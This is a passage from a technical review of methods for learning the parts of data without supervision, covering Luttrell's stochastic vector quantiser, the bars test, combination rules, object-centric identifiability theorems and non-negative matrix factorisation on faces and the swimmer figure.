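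The 400 joint units and 40 factorial units compared earlier both divide each angle into 20 intervals, but the two codes are not equally accurate. As the code book grows, the joint code's error falls towards zero, whereas D₁ + D₂ for the factorial code cannot fall below about 4/(n + 1) because of noise from the random division of draws between the two circles.

For very many draws, the two errors are approximately

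joint: (4/n) tan²(π/√M)

factorial: (4/n) (2/cos²(2π/M) − 1).

With 8 units, these give errors of 16.3/n for the joint code and 12/n for the factorial one. The errors are 4/n and 5.4/n with 16 units, and 1.2/n and 4.2/n with 40. The two codes have equal errors at M ≈ 11.74, so above about 12 units the joint code is better for any number of draws. Luttrell warns against reading the picture with 40 units too literally. Factorial codes have a larger advantage on a torus with more dimensions.

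Below the limit, the number of draws matters. With a single draw, a factorial code represents one angle and gives no information about the other. In the 1999 talk, Luttrell plots the boundary on a stability diagram of the number of draws against the number of units, and reports a training run on each side of it. With 8 units, each unit learned a patch when there were 5 draws and a collar when there were 20. These runs support the algebra, which compares only two symmetrical arrangements and does not rule out others.

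The algebra also seems to conflict with the simulations in which very large n gave a form of principal components analysis, with probabilities that depended on the whole input. A likely explanation is that every error in the formulas above shrinks as 1/n, so with enough draws the advantage of the factorial code is too small to guide training.

The limit of 12 is specific to the torus. The two-object experiment gave a factorial code with 16 units, and Luttrell gives two reasons why its inputs do not form a torus. As one object moves round the line, its image follows a closed curve that bends through all 24 dimensions, whereas the torus is built from flat circles. And swapping the objects leaves the input unchanged, so each input corresponds to two points on a torus.

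Curvature matters because it reduces the error when the draws miss one of the parts. The best guess for that part is then its average. If its values are spread evenly along a straight line of length L, the guess has a mean squared error of L²/12. If the same line is bent into a circle, the average is the centre, and every point is at squared distance L²/4π² from it, less than a third as much. Luttrell finds that on flat input spaces the error from a missed coordinate is always too large for a factorial code to beat a joint code. Large code books favour joint codes even on a torus, because each unit then covers a patch so small that it is almost flat.

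### Waveforms and heartbeats

The talk also applies the quantiser to mixed signals. In one run, Luttrell added two different waveforms with a random shift between them, plus noise, and trained 10 units with 20 draws. Each reference vector became one of the two waveforms at a particular phase, or point in its cycle. Each unit responded to only one of the waveforms, and only when that waveform's phase was within a limited range.

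Every unit in this code corresponds to something that went into the input, but each waveform is split among several units, as is each circle of the torus. To report how much of a waveform is present, one would have to group its units and add their contributions. A reader can easily group them by eye in the picture because the two waveforms look different, but the quantiser does not label the groups.

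The other mixed-signal run used a real eight-channel recording of electrical heart activity from a pregnant woman. The mother's heartbeat appears as large spikes, and noise masks the heartbeat of the foetus. Luttrell first whitened the data, which means rescaling and combining the channels so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The quantiser had 16 units and 20 draws. After limited training, only some units had converged. Luttrell attributes the widely spaced spikes in some of the plotted outputs to the mother's heart, and the closely spaced spikes in others to the faster heart of the foetus.

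This is weaker evidence of correspondence than the synthetic runs provide. The spacing of the spikes is a sensible clue, but there is no separate recording of the foetal heart to compare with the output. The plots also show w(y)·x, the product of each unit's encoder weights w(y) and the input x, before the units compete for probability. They don't show the reference vectors or the contributions. They therefore show that the encoder can distinguish the two heartbeats, but not how well the sum reconstructs each one.

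*The Development of Dominance Stripes and Orientation Maps* (Luttrell, 2010) also used real data, a photograph of a texture, and reports patterns like those in the visual cortex of mammals. But its network makes one draw per input, so the reconstruction is not a sum of several units' vectors.

### A three-stage network read as logic

In the most elaborate simulation, Luttrell gave a chain of three quantisers data with a known hierarchy. Luttrell chose a root angle uniformly at random and split it into two branches, subtracting a random amount between 0 and 90 degrees for one and adding another random amount from the same range for the other. Splitting each branch again gave four angles, φ₁ to φ₄. Each is uniformly distributed, but φ₁ and φ₂ are more closely related to each other than to φ₃ and φ₄. The network received the cosine and sine of each angle, eight numbers in all.

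The three quantisers had 16, 8 and 4 units, made 20 draws each, and had error weights of 1, 5 and 0.1. The large weight on the second stage encouraged the first to become factorial, as with the two objects. After training, the first stage had a separate group of units for each of the four angles. The second had one group for φ₁ + φ₂ and another for φ₃ + φ₄, and the third encoded the sum of all four. The differences between angles disappeared over the successive stages, beginning with the smallest.

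Luttrell describes this as self-organisation, and the groups did form in training without labels. However, Luttrell used knowledge of the data to choose the size of each stage, allowing four units for every angle, or combination of angles, that the stage was expected to encode. Someone with an unfamiliar data set would have to find these sizes by trial and error.

To read the network, Luttrell kept only the largest components of the reference vectors and traced them from the top stage down to the input. Each of the four top units then had a short logical expression. The one for the first unit is

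not x₂ and x₃ and x₅ and x₈,

where "not x₂" means that x₂ is strongly negative. The second unit has the same expression with every sign reversed. The third and fourth form another such pair, using the other four inputs.

The way the angles were generated is consistent with this reading. On average, φ₁ is a quarter turn behind the root angle, φ₂ and φ₃ are equal to it, and φ₄ is a quarter turn ahead. When the root angle is 0, sin φ₁ is typically near −1, while cos φ₂, cos φ₃ and sin φ₄ are near 1. The first expression contains these four components, x₂, x₃, x₅ and x₈, with the same signs. The other three expressions match root angles of a half turn and of a quarter turn in either direction. The top units thus stand for a common cause of the four angles, which is not one of the vectors added to make the input.

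The expressions are approximate. Luttrell raised the threshold slightly to keep them short, which removed some components that the network diagram still shows. He expects a good approximation of more complex data would usually need the continuous values.

The diagrams of this network show reference vectors because, in Luttrell's words, they are "easier to interpret than weight vectors". A first-stage reference vector is in the same space as the input, so plotting it like an input shows what the unit adds. A weight vector is harder to interpret because the units compete, so each unit's response also depends on the weights of all the others. In the analysis of the torus, Luttrell also says that the summing decoder gives each unit a "clearly identifiable contribution" to the reconstruction.

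Luttrell reports that in optimal solutions the reference vector is typically close to a multiple of the weight vector, and sometimes forces the two to be parallel to speed up training. The plots of w(y)·x for the heartbeats are therefore of some use as an indirect guide to the reference vectors.

### Few constituents, smooth shapes and little overlap

The units match the constituents only if the data meet conditions that the decoder does not impose. Luttrell states two of them: the image consists of a discrete number of constituents, each of which some reference vector can represent, and these constituents rarely overlap.

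The number of constituents in each input also has to be small compared with the number of draws. If an input has k equally strong parts that do not overlap, each part's unit gets 1/k of the draws. With n draws, the expected sampling error is (k − 1)/n of the input's squared length. For 20 draws, the error is 5% with two parts, 20% with five and 45% with ten. The chance of missing at least one part rises from two in a million to about 6% and then 79%. More draws would reduce both, but n also affects which kind of code is best, so it can't be increased freely.

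The shapes must be smooth as well. As an object moves across a row of pixels, its image traces a curve through the space of inputs, and the sigmoid encoder cuts pieces off that curve with flat boundaries. Luttrell shows that this works well for a hump one pixel wide, whose curve is smooth and bulges outward. A hump a quarter of a pixel wide gives a curve with sharp points and inward bends, which flat boundaries cannot divide neatly. For a similar reason, Luttrell considers the method unsuitable for categorical data, where an input has one of only a few states. It is meant for raw sensor readings, in which each object covers several samples.

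The condition on overlap is about how the constituents combine. In the two-object data, overlapping humps add, so the additive model remains correct. When the objects' positions are independent, the objects are within three pixels of each other in about 29% of inputs, and the units still separated them. Luttrell recognises that the model fails when one object hides another, and assumes constituents are sparse enough for this to be rare. None of the simulations includes such a case.

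## The bars test and parts that overlap

Földiák designed the bars test in 1990. Each image is a small grid on which full-length horizontal and vertical bars appear independently with a fixed probability. Bars often cross, and a pixel where two bars cross looks like any other bar pixel, so the overlapping parts do not add. *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning* (Saund, 1995) describes Földiák's version, an 8 × 8 grid with 16 possible bars. Each bar is present with probability 1/8, so images have two bars on average. The ideal code has 16 units, one for each bar.

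A quantiser with a single winner has to store whole images instead. Sixteen independent bars can produce 65,026 different images, slightly fewer than 2¹⁶ because all eight rows give the same solid block as all eight columns. Of these, 120 contain exactly two bars. Saund counts any model whose activities must sum to 1 as a single-cause model, although Luttrell's quantiser separated two objects under that restriction. The restriction would still be awkward here, because the number of bars varies and fewer than a third of the images in the test contain exactly two.

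### How causes combine at a crossing

A *multiple-cause model* treats each bar as a hidden cause of the image and lets several causes be active at once, so it needs a rule for pixels that more than one cause affects. Suppose one cause alone would give a pixel the value p and another alone would give it q, where 0 is the background and 1 is a full-strength bar.

| Rule | Formula | p = 1, q = 0 | p = 1, q = 1 | p = ½, q = ½ |
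| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | p + q | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| Maximum | max(p, q) | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The choice of rule makes no difference where only one bar covers a pixel. Where two bars cross, the sum gives 2, a value that never occurs in the data. Noisy-or treats p and q as probabilities, so the pixel stays blank only if both causes independently fail to fill it. Under the maximum, the stronger cause alone sets the value. *Competition and Multiple Cause Models* (Dayan and Zemel, 1995) proposed a rule that is more competitive than noisy-or but less so than a mixture of experts, in which exactly one cause generates each output.

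Suppose a 5 × 5 image contains one horizontal and one vertical bar, and two units store these bars. If both units have activity 1, their sum is correct at eight of the nine bar pixels but gives 2 instead of 1 at the crossing, for a squared error of 1. Lowering both activities to 5/6 reduces the error to 2/3, the lowest possible with these two units. To reproduce every possible bars image exactly, an additive code needs reference vectors that span all 25 dimensions of the grid, such as one unit per pixel. The ten bars span only nine dimensions, so a code that reconstructs every image perfectly cannot be using only the bars as its reference vectors.

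### Models that add, and Saund's objection

Zemel and Hinton's cooperative vector quantiser selects one unit from each of several code books and adds the selected vectors. In *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm*, Ghahramani (1995) derives a training method that alternates between inferring which units produced each image and refitting the reference vectors. The best choice in one code book depends on the choices in all the others, so with d code books of k units each, exact inference has to consider kᵈ combinations for every image. To reduce this computation, Ghahramani uses random sampling or an approximation that treats the choices as independent.

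In the first of two small tests, each 4 × 4 image combined one horizontal and one vertical line, and the model had two code books of four units each. After about a dozen rounds of training, one code book held the horizontal lines and the other the vertical ones. The second test used 6 × 6 images containing a cross, a diagonal line and a hollow square, each in one of 16 positions. Ghahramani trained three code books of 16 units each on 300 of the 4,096 possible images. Each code book specialised in one shape, but the one for diagonal lines did so only "mostly".

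Also, no amount of data can uniquely determine the vectors in two cooperating code books. Adding any vector c to every vector in one book and subtracting it from every vector in the other leaves the output unchanged, because each reconstruction adds one vector from each book. The stored vectors may therefore look nothing like lines, even though the code sorts the images correctly.

Saund objects to sums because they let errors cancel. Each of nine test images has a black rectangle in one of three positions on the left and another in one of three positions on the right. Principal components analysis reproduces all nine exactly from their average and four further vectors. But the vectors span both halves, so they don't show that the two rectangles move independently. One vector can cancel another's errors on the right side, so these errors don't increase the reconstruction error. When active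 units give a pixel conflicting values, Saund's alternative rule assigns it a neutral value, which counts as an error. Training with this rule produced six units, three for each side.

Saund used noisy-or for the bars. The model found all 16 bars in Földiák's data, and found them again when each bar appeared with probability 0.625, an average of ten per image. The second result matters because Földiák and Zemel had obtained one unit per bar by favouring codes with few active units, a preference that poorly fits images with ten bars. Saund's model did not need this preference because noisy-or matched how bars combine where they cross.

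### The maximum, and how often training succeeds

Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction*, built a model that combines overlapping parts by taking their maximum. The maximum only approximates one object hiding another, because the nearer object sets the pixel whether or not it is brighter. If an object of brightness 0.4 hides one of 0.9, the pixel shows 0.4, but the maximum gives 0.9 and the sum gives 1.3. When brightness is non-negative, the maximum is never further from the correct value than the sum is.

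The standard comparison uses a 5 × 5 grid, ten bars that each appear with probability 0.2, and 500 images. A run succeeds if each bar, shown alone, most strongly activates a different unit. Lücke and Sahani ran each of three training methods for their model from 100 random starts and took the figures for older models from the literature.

| Model | Rule | Runs that found all ten bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
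| Saund | Noisy-or | 27% |
| Dayan and Zemel | More competitive than noisy-or | 69%, after training without overlap |
| Lücke and Sahani | Maximum | 81%, 96% and over 99% |

Saund's model can represent the bars, so the 27% probably reflects training that gets stuck. Saund recommends adding units one at a time for this reason. When one of Lücke and Sahani's methods failed, two units typically stored the same bar and a third stored a weak mixture of two bars. With 12 units instead of 10, all three methods found every bar in every run. The results in the table therefore depend on the training procedure and the number of spare units as well as the combination rule.

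A harder version has 16 bars, each two pixels wide, on a 9 × 9 grid, so that neighbouring parallel bars overlap too. Two of the methods based on the maximum found all 16 bars in each of 25 runs, and the third missed one bar in one run. Lücke and Sahani compare these results with ten methods that Spratling had tested on the same data. Nine were less reliable, including several forms of non-negative matrix factorisation, an additive method covered in the next section. The tenth, non-negative sparse coding, matched the best results although it too adds its parts. An additive code can therefore do well despite using the wrong rule where bars cross, presumably because the preference for few active units outweighed the errors there.

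All three methods based on the maximum need some images with few bars. In the standard test, about 27% of images contain exactly one bar. When Lücke and Sahani removed every image with fewer than two bars, one method still found all ten bars in 37 of 100 runs, or 69 of 100 with noise added. When they removed every image with fewer than three, all the methods failed. The methods usually succeeded when images averaged four bars, as long as some images had few. With 16 bars on an 8 × 8 grid, success rates were 80%, 76% and 100%, though only about 5% of such images contain a single bar. The need for images with few bars resembles the separability condition for additive codes, which requires the data to contain each part alone. But the failure may be partly due to the training methods, whose approximations assume that few causes are active.

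The right rule also depends on how one records the data. The pressure waves of two sounds add. But a spectrogram shows the power in each frequency band over time, usually on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the louder sound dominates. If two sounds have 30 and 20 decibels in some band, the mixture has about 30.4, which is close to the maximum and far from the sum of 50. Lücke and Sahani mixed recordings of six speech sounds and trained on 500 logarithmic spectrograms. One of three methods recovered all six sounds in 21 of 25 runs, and the other two did so in every run. Changing the scale can also restore a sum. If parts multiply, taking logarithms makes them add, as Lachapelle and colleagues point out.

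Without the sum, the effects of silencing each unit separately may not add up to the whole image. In the 5 × 5 example, under either the maximum or noisy-or, silencing the horizontal bar blanks only four of its five pixels, because the vertical bar still fills the crossing. Silencing only the vertical bar blanks four others. The two effects account for eight of the nine pixels, and neither includes the crossing.

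### Giving each pixel to one part

Another way out is to forbid overlap, which makes the choice of rule irrelevant. Ross and Zemel (2002), in *Multiple Cause Vector Quantization*, start from the cooperative quantiser and assign each input dimension to a single code book. The vector selected from that code book sets the value there, and the other code books have no say. The reconstruction of dimension d is

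x̂_d = Σ g_dk m_kj μ_dkj, summed over code books k and their vectors j.

Here g_dk is the probability that dimension d belongs to code book k, m_kj is the probability that vector j is selected from that code book, and μ_dkj is that vector's value for dimension d. The code is still additive because m_kj is an activity and the products g_dk μ_dkj over all dimensions make up a reference vector. Training forces the assignments g to be the same for every image, and they begin soft and gradually harden.

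Ross and Zemel first tried the model on 11 × 11 images of a box, a triangle and a cross. Each shape always occupied the same columns but could appear at any height. The model had three code books of five vectors each and was trained on 100 images, none of which had all three shapes near the top. Each code book came to represent one shape, and the model accurately reconstructed a new image with all three near the top. Its 15 vectors can be combined in 5³ = 125 ways, whereas an ordinary quantiser with 15 vectors can output only 15 images.

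The second experiment used 19 × 19 photographs of faces, with six code books of twelve vectors each. For both data sets, Ross and Zemel compared reconstruction errors on 629 test images after matching the methods on the total number of bits to store the model and encode the images. The errors are root mean squares, for pixel values between −1 and 1.

| Method | Shapes | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
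| Multiple cause vector quantisation | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Principal components analysis | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Vector quantisation | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a method found the parts. On the shapes, principal components analysis scored within 0.01 of the best, even though each of its vectors covers the whole image. On the faces, its error was about half that of the model that divides faces into parts.

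The face parts are also harder to judge than the shapes, because nobody assembled the photographs from known pieces. Each part the model finds is a set of pixels whose values vary together, much like the blocks that Luttrell wanted the data to determine. Some of these pixels are not adjacent, such as those of the two eyes. We cannot tell from the photographs whether a pair of eyes is one part of a face or two.

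Fixed assignments suit inputs whose dimensions have fixed meanings. Ross and Zemel also applied the model to film ratings and word counts, where each film or word always has the same place in the input. With images of faces, the poses need to be similar. The model would fail on Luttrell's humps, because either object can cover any pixel, and on the bars, because every pixel lies on one horizontal and one vertical bar.

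### Theorems for decoders that draw one object at a time

Neural networks can assign pixels differently in each image. An *object-centric* model divides its code into *slots*, groups of numbers that are each meant to describe one object, and a neural decoder turns the slots into a picture. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain conditions the slots must match the true objects.

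They assume that a smooth, invertible process generates each image from true slots, all of the same size, and they place two conditions on it. The process has to be *compositional*, meaning that in any given image no pixel depends on more than one slot. It also has to be *irreducible*, which prevents one slot from holding two objects. To define this, take the pixels that a slot affects and divide them into any two sets, S₁ and S₂. Let J_S be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the numbers in the slot. Irreducibility requires that

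rank(J_S₁∪S₂) < rank(J_S₁) + rank(J_S₂).

The rank is the number of independent ways the pixels can change. If a slot holds the brightness of two lamps that dim separately, each lamp's pixels have rank 1 and together they have rank 2, so the condition fails and the lamps count as two objects. If a single number controls the brightness of both lamps, the combined rank is 1 and they count as one object.

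If a smooth, invertible encoder has an inverse, the decoder, that is also compositional, then by the theorem each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true slot. The proof is by contradiction, starting from a learned slot that affects pixels from two different objects. If that slot held all the information needed for those pixels, the remaining slots would have too little capacity for the rest of the scene, and the encoder could not be invertible. If it held less, another slot would have to affect at least one of the same pixels, and the decoder would not be compositional. The objects can be statistically dependent in any way, provided every combination of slot values remains possible.

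Banning overlap can therefore recover the true parts when the reference vectors are fixed. Suppose K true reference vectors have no nonzero entries in common, their activities vary freely, and a learned code with K non-overlapping vectors reconstructs every input. Each learned vector must then be a combination of true ones. No two learned vectors can include the same part, so each of the K vectors contains exactly one of the K parts. In the earlier example, banning overlap would have singled out (3,0) and (0,1) without any ban on negative activities. The ban gives the right answer only if the true parts do not overlap either.

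Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem for additive decoders allows overlap but requires the objects' contributions to the image to be nonlinear enough. At every point in the training data, the first and second derivatives of each object's contribution with respect to the numbers in its own slot, taken together for all the objects, must be linearly independent. Two balls with two coordinates each have four first derivatives and six second derivatives in total, so the image needs at least ten pixels.

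If this condition holds and additive decoding reconstructs the training data exactly, each learned slot depends on a single true slot in the neighbourhood of any training example. The matching between learned and true slots could still differ between distant regions of the data unless two further conditions hold. A continuous path within the training set must connect any two training configurations, and different values of a slot must always give different contributions. Each learned contribution then equals a true one plus a constant image, and the constants sum to zero over all the objects. The cooperative quantiser has the same freedom, since a vector c can be subtracted from every entry in one code book and added to every entry in the other.

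The theorem also gives a guarantee about combinations that never appeared in training. Lachapelle and colleagues trained decoders on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. The additive decoders could generate the missing images. Their score for matching slots to balls on such images averaged 89.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for non-additive decoders. In another experiment, where the positions of the balls depended on each other, the averages were 99.9 for additive decoders and 78.1 for non-additive ones.

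Neither the bars test nor Luttrell's two-object data satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires slots that vary continuously, but a bar is either present or absent, and Luttrell's humps sit at whole-number positions. It also excludes objects that look alike, because swapping them changes the slots but not the image. One code with fixed vectors separated the humps and others separated the bars, so the known sufficient conditions are far from necessary.

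### When one object affects another

Neither theorem applies when one object occludes another. As the edge of the near object moves across a pixel, it changes how much of the far object shows there, so the pixel depends on both slots and their effects do not add. Lachapelle and colleagues excluded images with occlusion from the data for freely moving balls because additive decoders cannot model occlusion.

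Object-centric models used in practice usually avoid the problem by not being strictly additive. Their decoders produce a picture and a set of scores for each slot. At each pixel, the decoder normalises the scores across slots into weights that sum to 1, then outputs the weighted average of the pictures. A high score for the near object suppresses the far one. But each object's weight then depends on every other object's slot, so the theorem for additive decoders doesn't apply.

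Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the theory to objects that interact, as when a cylinder reflects in the side of a cube. They propose that the parts of one object interact in more complex ways than different objects do, and they measure this complexity by derivatives. Slots have no interaction if they never affect the same pixel, at most first-order interaction if the mixed second derivatives between them are zero, as in an additive decoder, and at most second-order interaction if the mixed third derivatives are zero. They assume that, for some n, different slots have at most nth-order interaction, but no slot can be split into two groups of numbers with at most nth-order interaction between them.

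With some further assumptions, this is enough to recover the objects and to handle new combinations of them. The 2023 theorems are roughly the cases n = 0 and n = 1. *Interaction Asymmetry* adds a proof for n = 2 and conjectures that the result holds for every n. At n = 2, a decoder may multiply activities that belong to different objects. The image then no longer divides into one contribution per object, but the theorem still guarantees that the objects can be recovered.

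Even at n = 2, the theory generally does not cover occlusion, because the far object's appearance is multiplied by a curved function of the near object's position, and the third derivatives of that product are not zero. *Interaction Asymmetry* derives a method from the theory that is less strict than the proofs. It trains a Transformer, a standard neural network design, with a penalty on interactions between slots. On two synthetic image sets, the method separated objects about as well as models with more specialised designs, a result the paper describes as preliminary evidence.

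Even when a decoder draws new combinations correctly, the encoder may still encode them incorrectly. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that both will handle new combinations if the decoder is suitably structured and training enforces consistency between the two. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compares object-centric codes with ordinary image codes on questions about rendered scenes containing unseen combinations of object properties. Object-centric codes did better on the harder combinations and needed fewer training images. Ordinary image codes did better only on the easier combinations, and typically needed much more computation in the network that answered the questions.

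When objects partly hide one another, a network's internal vectors can stay closer to a sum of objects than the pixels do. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that in models that turn an image or a text into a single vector, the vector for a scene is approximately a sum of one vector per object. With three objects, some partly hidden, a classifier could still read the objects' properties with 91 to 93% accuracy. Editing the sum was less reliable. Occlusion lowered scores from 0.76 to 0.65 on a retrieval test that depends on replacing one object's vector with another's.

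In video, an object can vanish behind another and return, and the code should give it the same slot throughout. *iSEE* (2026), a paper on learning that hidden objects continue to exist, calls occlusion an open problem for these models and cites two examples from earlier work. In longer videos with occlusions, the slots of the VideoSAUR model can switch to different objects. DDLP represents a scene with small units called particles, and sometimes two objects share a particle or a large object is split over several.

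## Non-negative matrix factorisation on faces and stick figures

In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung proposed a simpler way to obtain parts, which was to forbid negative numbers. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a collection of images, the columns of X, by the product WH, where W again holds the reference vectors and H the activities. Every entry of W and H must be zero or positive, so a unit can brighten a pixel but never darken it, and cannot cancel what another unit has added. The method has no separate code books and, unlike multiple cause vector quantisation, no rule that assigns each pixel to one part.

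This gives some reason to expect the reference vectors to represent parts. A vector that covers a mouth and an eyebrow brightens both whenever its unit is active, so it is of little use for a face with the same mouth and a different eyebrow. A vector limited to pixels that are usually bright together can be used in more images. This intuition doesn't prove that training will find the parts.

### Updates that keep the signs

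In *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Lee and Seung (2001) analyse two objectives: the squared error ‖X − WH‖² and a divergence, the sum over all entries of X log(X/WH) − X + WH. Minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the likelihood they used for faces in 1999.

For the squared error, take one image x with current reconstruction x̂. The new activity of unit i is

aᵢ × (wᵢ·x)/(wᵢ·x̂).

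The numerator measures how much the reference vector overlaps the image, and the denominator measures how much it overlaps the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too dim where wᵢ is bright, the ratio exceeds 1 and the activity rises. The matching rule for the reference vectors multiplies each entry of W by the corresponding entry of XHᵀ and divides it by the corresponding entry of WHHᵀ.

Suppose the image is (3,2), the reference vectors are (1,0) and (1,1), and both activities start at 1. The reconstruction is (2,1), and the two ratios are 3/2 and 5/3. Multiplying the activities by these ratios lowers the squared error from 2 to 0.14. Further updates bring the activities towards 1 and 2, which reproduce the image exactly.

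Nothing in these ratios can be negative, so multiplying by them never changes a sign. Ordinary gradient descent would add η(wᵢ·x − wᵢ·x̂) to the activity, where η is the step size, and a large step could overshoot below zero. The multiplicative rule is the same step with η = aᵢ/(wᵢ·x̂), so the step shrinks as the activity approaches zero. (An entry that starts at exactly zero stays there.)

Lee and Seung prove that neither rule ever increases its objective. At each step they construct a simpler function that lies on or above the objective and equals it at the current values. The update moves to the lowest point of that function, where the objective can't be higher than before. The rules are not guaranteed to find the best code, because the objective is convex in W alone and in H alone but not in both together. Different random starts can therefore lead to different reference vectors.

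### The face experiment

Lee and Seung trained 49 units on 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, hand-aligned on a 19 × 19 pixel grid. After 500 rounds of updates, many reference vectors showed localised features, including several mouths and noses in different positions or shapes. Each face activated only some of the units.

They applied vector quantisation and principal components analysis to the same images, again with 49 vectors each. The quantiser stored whole faces. The principal components also covered the whole face, but they had positive and negative regions that cancelled one another when combined to reconstruct individual faces. All three methods approximate X as WH and differ only in their constraints on W and H.

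The method also worked on text. Lee and Seung represented 30,991 encyclopedia articles by their counts of 15,276 words and trained 200 units. The units grouped related words, and the method represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining a unit for courts with one for the president and Congress.

The evidence that the method had learned parts of faces was visual. In *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, Spratling (2006) objects that such experiments offered only a subjective assessment. He adds that some of the learned patches roughly match parts of a face, but others are arbitrary blobs. Lee and Seung did not expect their result to hold for every collection of images, and thought that objects seen from very different viewpoints would probably need a model with several layers.

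### When non-negativity is enough

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), asked when the factorisation is unique and when it recovers the true parts. They begin with a case in which no pixel is ever completely dark, where non-negativity still allows many codes. For example, if images have two pixels whose values always lie between 0.2 and 1, the reference vectors (1,0) and (0,1) can reproduce all of them with non-negative activities, but so can (1,0.1) and (0.1,1).

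Zeros in the data exclude such alternatives, and Lee and Seung happened to create some when they prepared the photographs. They rescaled each image to a mean and standard deviation of 0.25, then set negative values to zero. Any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than its image's average therefore became 0.

Donoho and Stodden prove their main result for images that are sums of P parts, each of which appears in one of A positions. Their theorem makes two demands on the data:

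- Every part, in every position, lights at least one pixel that no other part or position lights.
- The data include all Aᴾ combinations of positions.

A code with A × P units then necessarily recovers each part in each position, up to order and scale, provided its reference vectors lie in the space that the true ones span. They call the first condition separability, a term used earlier in this report to mean that each part appears alone in some input. Exchanging the rows and columns of X turns one condition into the other, because it exchanges pixels with inputs and reference vectors with activities.

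An example with two limbs shows why the images must include every combination of positions. Suppose one unit represents both arms raised. An image with the left arm raised and the right arm lowered can't use this unit, because it would light pixels that are dark in the image. If each arm has four positions and every combination occurs, a code with one unit per combination needs 16 units, so 8 units are too few.

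The theorem as published fails when each part has only two positions. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) give a counterexample in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. Two parts with two positions each produce four images. A separate code, with one unit for each part in each position, and a joint code, with one unit for each whole image, both need four units and reproduce the images exactly. Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore add the condition that A, the number of positions, exceeds 2.

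The theorem can't explain the success with faces. If the 49 units stood for, say, seven features in seven versions each, complete sampling would require 7⁷ = 823,543 different faces, but Lee and Seung had only 2,429. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet them doesn't count against Lee and Seung's result.

### The torso that belongs to every limb

To test the theory, Donoho and Stodden drew a stick figure of a swimmer. It has four limbs, each in one of four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each limb covers six pixels, and a 12-pixel torso in the centre is the same in every image. They ran Lee and Seung's program and displayed 16 reference vectors. Each matched one limb in one position, but several also contained a trace of the torso.

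Every image shows exactly one position of each limb, so a code with a unit for each limb position has four active units per image. If all four left-arm units also hold a share t₁ of the torso's brightness, all four right-arm units a share t₂, and the units for the two legs t₃ and t₄, then the torso receives t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ in every image. Any non-negative shares that sum to 1 therefore reproduce all 256 images exactly, and the shares can differ from one torso pixel to the next. Pan and Doshi-Velez prove that the images have infinitely many exact factorisations when they include the torso, but only one when it is removed.

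Donoho and Stodden's theorem does not prevent the torso from being merged into a limb. If the whole torso is added to the left arm, the resulting 16 parts satisfy all the theorem's conditions, and the same is true if it is added to the right arm instead. Each code is unique within the space that its reference vectors span, but the two spaces are different.

A seventeenth unit could hold the whole torso, or it could equally hold half of it and leave the rest in the limb units. The data contain no images of limbs without a torso. Adding four such images that together showed every limb in every position would keep the torso out of the limb units, because a unit with torso pixels could not be used to reconstruct those images.

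Donoho and Stodden regard the torso as a minor departure from their conditions, which is fair if the aim is to find the limbs. But which unit supplied the torso depends on which code training happened to find. According to Pan and Doshi-Velez's analysis, the problem extends beyond a fixed background, because any pixel that a limb covers in all of its positions, such as one at the shoulder, can move to other limbs in the same way.

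Extra constraints can determine which units include the torso, and the result depends on the constraint. With a separate torso unit, the reference vectors contain 12 torso pixels in total. If the torso is included with one limb, it is repeated in the units for that limb's four positions, for a total of 48 pixels. If it is divided equally among the limbs, it appears in all 16 units, for a total of 192. A preference for reference vectors with few bright pixels therefore favours a separate torso unit. A preference for few active units favours including the torso in the limb units, because each image then needs four units instead of five.

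Experiments with the swimmer bear out how much depends on the constraint:

- *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) found that plain and sparse factorisation mixed the parts, and that forbidding the reconstruction to exceed the input at any pixel separated them.
- One of the penalties in *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-Divergence* (2011) divided the torso equally among the four limbs.
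- *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024) started with 50 units and a penalty on differences between reference vectors, and recovered the torso and all 16 limb positions as 17 separate units. The surplus units held only faint noise.

### Later uniqueness theorems

Much of the later theory on uniqueness places conditions on the activities. Qi, van der Heijden and Prins (2025) review the main results in *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models*. If the data contain each part alone, the code is unique up to scale among those whose reference vectors are themselves inputs, but codes with other reference vectors may also fit the data.

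A weaker condition allows every input to be a mixture. If the inputs are rescaled so that the entries of each sum to 1, three reference vectors form the corners of a triangle that must enclose all the inputs. Many triangles usually do, and the *minimum-volume* method chooses the smallest. The answer is unique if the activities are "sufficiently scattered". Under this condition, no part has to appear alone, but each part must be completely absent from some inputs. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) points out that uniqueness here does not require the reference vectors to be non-negative, which was half of Lee and Seung's original constraint.

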